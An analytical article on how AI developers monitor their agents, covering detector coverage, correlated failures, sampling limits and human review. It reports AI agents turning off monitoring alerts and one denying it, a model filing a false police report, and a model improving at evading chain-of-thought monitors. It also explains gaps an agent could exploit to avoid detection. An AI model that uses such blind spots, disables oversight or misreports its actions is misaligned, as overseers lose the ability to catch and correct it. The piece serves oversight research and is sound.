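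At 0.2%, a single bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of review. If an incident extends over n transcripts and the sampling is random, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is

1 − 0.998ⁿ.

With 100 transcripts, this chance is about 18%, and reaching 50% takes 347 transcripts. Sampling can therefore reveal frequent behavior in a model's ordinary work, but it is a poor way to catch a rare event, even with a perfect monitor.

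Later review also takes time. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, describes a false report that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. By October, the company had cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents this sort of harm without relying on a detector.

METR has examined Anthropic's monitoring twice. In March, David Rein spent three weeks testing part of it and found that some agent traffic could escape review and that very basic manipulation could fool the monitors. Anthropic fixed one of the faults in less than 24 hours. In October, METR reviewed the risk report and found areas of reduced coverage and human review that ran days behind. METR concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

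Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. If their conclusion is right, the safety argument will weaken as the models improve, unless the monitoring improves too. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

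### Google DeepMind's three measures

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats AI agents as possible insider threats, as a company might treat employees who could turn against it. The plan draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and proposes judging a monitoring system by its coverage, its ability to detect failures and its response time.

These three measures multiply. Suppose monitoring covers 85% of an agent's traffic, detects 80% of the failures there, and leads to a timely response to 70% of those it detects. It then prevents harm from about 48% of failures. A perfect detector would raise this only to about 60%. The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly over the traffic. An agent that knew where the gaps were might misbehave only there, and the figure could fall to zero.

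DeepMind used a prototype to review about a million tasks by coding agents after the fact, and based a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark on it. Most flagged events turned out to be misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. DeepMind's vice-president for security, John Flynn, told Fortune that part of the plan was already in use, but the company has not specified which measures. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system, so there is less evidence about it than about the other two companies' systems.

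### What five detectors can miss together

It is tempting to assume that enough mediocre detectors make a good one. If five detectors each catch 60% of failures, each misses 40%. Suppose that their mistakes are independent and that one flag is enough to get a case reviewed. The chance that all five miss a failure is then

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024,

or about 1%.

Now suppose that 10% of failures are invisible to all five, perhaps because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. Each detector still catches 60% of failures overall, so it must catch two-thirds of the visible ones. If the detectors are independent on those, the share that all five miss is

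0.10 + 0.90 × (1/3)⁵ = 0.1037,

or about 10%. Tests of each detector by itself would give the same 60% in both situations, although the combined system misses ten times as many failures in one as in the other.

| Number of detectors | Missed if all mistakes are independent | Missed if 10% of failures are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
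| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

Monitors from one model family are likely to resemble the last column more than the middle one. They usually share much of their training text and had similar training, so they may classify the same actions as normal and accept the same excuses. Running five copies reduces random oversights but not shared misjudgements. Models from different developers may differ more usefully, as the three in Echo's vulnerability search did.

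The information a detector reads can matter as much as the model it uses. METR reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5 in which a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. Reading the reasoning had apparently led the monitor to judge the actions acceptable. Adding four more monitors that read the same reasoning would probably have helped little, while adding one that saw only the actions would have helped a great deal. When the actions look innocent, the monitor that reads the reasoning would be the useful one, so there is a good argument for running both.

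OpenAI's system has some of this variety, because the probes read activations and the last automated stage reads network records. But the reviewer and the investigator both rely on the agent's transcript, including its reasoning, so both get worse if that text becomes less informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one in OpenAI's September release, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

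The 1% figure also doesn't apply to detectors in a sequence, where a failure missed at one stage can go no further. Suppose each of OpenAI's four automated stages passes on 90% of the real failures it receives and 10% of the harmless cases, with independent mistakes. Of a million harmless cases, only 100 would reach a person, which a small team can manage. But only about 66% of the real failures would reach a person (0.9⁴ is 0.656), so about a third would be missed.

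In this example, OpenAI's random 5% sample barely helps to catch more failures, raising the share that reaches the later stages from 90% to 90.5%. It is mainly useful for estimating how many failures the probes miss. If the later stages find three real failures in the sample, there were probably about 60 in all the traffic the probes had passed as harmless. This estimate leaves out any failures that the later stages also cannot recognise, including the invisible 10%.

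To learn about failures that its monitoring system misses, a company needs evidence from outside the system, such as complaints, failures that testers have planted, or damage discovered later. OpenAI uses agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave, then checks whether its safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to find.

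### Agents that maintain their own monitors

These calculations treat the detectors as fixed, but agents at AI companies now write and run some of the software that monitoring depends on. In October 2026, two agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and one then denied it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

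OpenAI replied that it had updated the automated reviewer for internal Codex use to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work and to stop any work that does not meet this requirement. It has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

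The agents might have given monitoring too little weight while trying to finish a task. The result is the same for someone relying on the alerts, and the agents' motive would mainly affect how often it happens again. The alarm thresholds were evidently set for more dramatic events than a loss of monitoring. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that calls the security team at once, and no automatic system stopped the work.

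Blocking this behaviour is sensible, but it may not remove its cause. thezvi has argued that finding problems through repeated use can work if it leads developers to the underlying cause, but that patching each symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI intends to look for the cause by rerunning the agents from the same point many times and examining their activations. Meanwhile, an easy precaution is to keep the records where an agent cannot change them, which OpenAI's September guidelines recommend, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

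### What people still do

People set the policy that the detectors apply. They decide what counts as a violation, how many false alarms to tolerate, which traffic to monitor and which alerts may wake someone. They also have to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, which no detector can settle. At OpenAI, research jobs that run agents need an approved safety case. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions on whether safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

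People also judge the cases that the detectors escalate. DeepMind's experience suggests that much of this work is telling a confused or overeager agent from a hostile one. OpenAI also tracks the flags throughout training and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

A case at Anthropic shows how little of the monitoring humans can end up doing. For 11 months from May 2025, a technical setting switched off the biological-weapons filters and the record of their alerts on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that about 50,000 contractors produced nearly 133 million exchanges on these platforms. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges for high-risk biological content.

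| Step | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Searched by Claude Sonnet 5 | about 133 million |
| Flagged | 1,197 |
| Flagged and from outside Anthropic's own teams | 440 |
| Left after setting aside deliberate safety tests | 62 |

People read the 62 and a sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The triage was very efficient, since only about one exchange in 1.4 million reached a human reader, but the result is reassuring almost entirely to the extent that Sonnet 5 was right not to flag the rest.

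The gap also shows why someone has to audit the system and not just its alerts. With both the filters and the record off, the platforms produced no warnings, just as they would have if nobody had asked about biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made similar, unknown problems more likely, and raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Regularly planting a harmless test case that should trigger a warning would be one way to notice such a failure sooner.

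AI has also begun to take part in audits. Before publishing the risk report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code and asked it to review the section on misalignment. After a 24-minute review, the model judged the section honest and broadly accurate but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. A person could check a specific objection like that against the documents more easily than they could verify the model's general approval.

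Finally, people respond to alarms. In September, staff read an alert three minutes after it arrived and then stopped OpenAI's most important training for 11 days. The company's planned automatic pause would handle the first and easiest part of that response. Someone would still have to find out what the agent had done, repair the gap and decide when it was safe to start again.
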